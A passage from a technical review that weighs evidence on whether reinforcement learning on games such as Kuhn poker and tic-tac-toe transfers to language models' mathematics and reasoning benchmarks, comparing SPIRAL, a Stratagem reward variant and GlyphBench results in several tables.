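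A more likely explanation is that games give the model practice in finishing its answers and formatting them correctly. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that rewarding only the format and length of answers substantially improved mathematics scores, even with clipping switched off. A game gives a similar reward, because a player loses by writing an unreadable move or never finishing a reply. The game and mathematics prompts that Feng and colleagues print for their extension of SPIRAL also end with the same instruction, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The SPIRAL model averaged 4,061 tokens of reasoning per move before training and 1,609 after 128 steps, as one would expect if it was learning to finish its answers.

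### How far SPIRAL's reply answers the objection

Liu and colleagues reply that training against a random opponent, which they compare to random rewards, collapsed instead of improving the model. But a random opponent does not make the reward random, because a model that plays legal moves and makes simple threats still wins more games. A collapsed run is also weak evidence of what a stable run with uninformative rewards would have done.

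Their runs against frozen opponents are better evidence. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 29.6% on the eight benchmarks after training on Kuhn poker against Mistral, and 33.4% after training against Gemini. The untrained model averaged 34.0%, and the model trained by self-play on the same game averaged 43.4%. Reinforcement learning on games therefore does not automatically raise a Qwen model's scores.

Training against Gemini raised the model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.2% to 55.5%, close to the 57.7% reached through self-play, but lowered its AMC score from 42.4% to 29.8%. Poker doesn't teach the law or chemistry that MMLU-Pro tests, so the gain there probably came from better answering habits developed through practice. Those habits could have helped in mathematics too, if the training had not damaged something else.

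The reply is good evidence against the idea that any reward would have worked, but it does not show that the model learned strategic reasoning from the games and applied it to mathematics. A run that rewards only valid moves would help test this too, as would a run that decides the reward by coin toss.

### A rerun with imitation first

In a partial replication, Li and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's three games but had them imitate Qwen3-32B first. A control group imitated the same teacher on logic, spatial and mathematics problems, using the same number of tokens. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and state tracking.

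| Model | Before | Imitation, other problems | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |

After imitation, self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points, much less than the ten points Liu and colleagues found when they started from a base model. For the first three models, imitating games worked about as well as imitating solutions to other problems. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing from imitating games but more than ten points from imitating the other solutions. The results suggest that the Qwen base models mostly gained a way of reasoning that they could also have learned without games.

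Li and colleagues also trained the models to imitate the boxed moves without the reasoning, which lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 28.8%. Learning to use the box is therefore not enough to raise the score. But this control also trained the model to skip its reasoning, so it does not show how practice in writing complete reasoned answers would affect the score.

Training on a wider variety of games helped. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% after imitation training on four families of games and 63.5% after imitation training on 23. Imitation training on the full collection, followed by self-play with the paper's own baseline, raised the average to 64.9%.

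### Stratagem: rewarding reasoning that should transfer

Winning a game does not require general reasoning, since a player can do well with rules such as "the king beats the queen". Feng and colleagues therefore designed Stratagem (April 2026), which adjusts SPIRAL's advantage for each game according to how the model reasoned:

*A* = (*R* − *b*) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

*R* is the result and *b* is SPIRAL's moving-average baseline. GPT-4 grades the reasoning to produce the other two quantities.

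- φ measures whether the reasoning could apply outside the game. It is 0.35 × abstraction + 0.35 × clear structure + 0.30 × use of general principles, with each grade 0, 0.5 or 1.
- ψ measures how the reasoning develops from turn to turn. It is 0.35 × deepening + 0.25 × adaptation + 0.40 × coherence, with each grade −1, 0 or 1.

The table applies the formula to four games with a baseline of zero.

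| Result | Reasoning | φ | ψ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Abstract and improving | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Win | Game-specific and deteriorating | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Loss | Abstract and improving | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Loss | Game-specific and deteriorating | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

The formula favors abstract reasoning in wins, as intended, but in losses it discourages abstract reasoning four times as strongly as game-specific reasoning, because φ also multiplies the negative advantage. If abstract reasoning leads to wins and losses equally often, its average advantage is 0.2, all from ψ. φ favors abstract reasoning only if such reasoning also leads to more wins.

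Feng and colleagues compared Stratagem with their own rerun of SPIRAL, using the official code and Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Benchmark | Before | SPIRAL rerun | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
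| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

The rerun also raised the average score, but by 4.4 points instead of SPIRAL's 10.5. Half of the 4.4 points came from Minerva Math. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours of training, compared with about 200 for the original, so the shorter run may be one reason for the smaller gain.

Scores also depend on how models are tested. The rerun's trained model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, below the 73.4% that Liu and colleagues report for the same model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several reported gains from reinforcement learning shrink or disappear when the original model is measured properly. They argue that such training should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples.

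Stratagem beat the rerun of SPIRAL by 5.8 points on average, but its average of 43.3% is slightly below the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues report for SPIRAL. Much of the lead comes from small tests. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 means three more problems solved. Without the two AIME tests and AMC, the average lead is 3.0 points. The gains of 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on MMLU-Pro are more convincing because those tests are larger.

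Blinded human graders also rated Stratagem's reasoning as more abstract and better developed than SPIRAL's, which shows that the reward changed the reasoning style as intended. It is less clear whether the style caused the higher scores, because the average was still 40.8% without ψ, even though φ alone should do little for abstraction unless abstract reasoning wins more often.

### One game or several

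Both studies also trained models on single games. The table shows averages over the same eight benchmarks.

| Training games | SPIRAL, original results | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 | Not tested |
| All three | 44.5 | 43.3 |

Kuhn poker was the best single game in both studies, which fits the idea that practice with probabilities and working through cases helps in mathematics. But each game on its own produced most of the gain, including a trading game that has little in common with competition mathematics. The benefit of using several games is also uncertain. In Stratagem, training on all three games beat Kuhn poker alone by 1.4 points, mostly because the model solved two more AIME problems and one more AMC problem. In SPIRAL, adding only tic-tac-toe to Kuhn poker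 lowered the average by two points.

### Transfer from single-player games

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compares games and mathematics more directly. The model sees a grid of text symbols and picks actions in puzzles, mazes, and arcade and survival games. These games are single-player, so the results provide no evidence about self-play or the choice of opponent.

They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, a second on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and exercises that none had trained on.

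| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Each kind of training was run only once, and a second run could easily shift a lead this small. The scores in the table are for answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, but the copy trained on mathematics did better at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

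Part of the improvement again came from finishing more answers. The share of answers that hit the 32,000-token limit fell from 22.6% before training to 6.5% after game training. If a little under half of the answers that no longer hit the limit were correct, they would account for the whole gain of 7.4 points. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced unfinished answers, so this does not explain why game training did better.

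Game training did not measurably change performance on competition mathematics. The model scored 78.6% before training and 78.4% after on seven recent AIME and HMMT competitions, with a limit of about 65,000 tokens per answer. Changes on two software-engineering benchmarks were also too small to distinguish from chance. SPIRAL similarly found that models that could already reason well gained little.

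Training on puzzles can improve results on harder mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics problems in either stage. The share of OlymMATH-Hard problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. These puzzles have no opponent, so competition does not seem necessary for transfer. Researchers could test whether it helps by training two copies of a model on the same game, one against itself and the other against a fixed program that is equally hard to beat, and comparing their mathematics scores.
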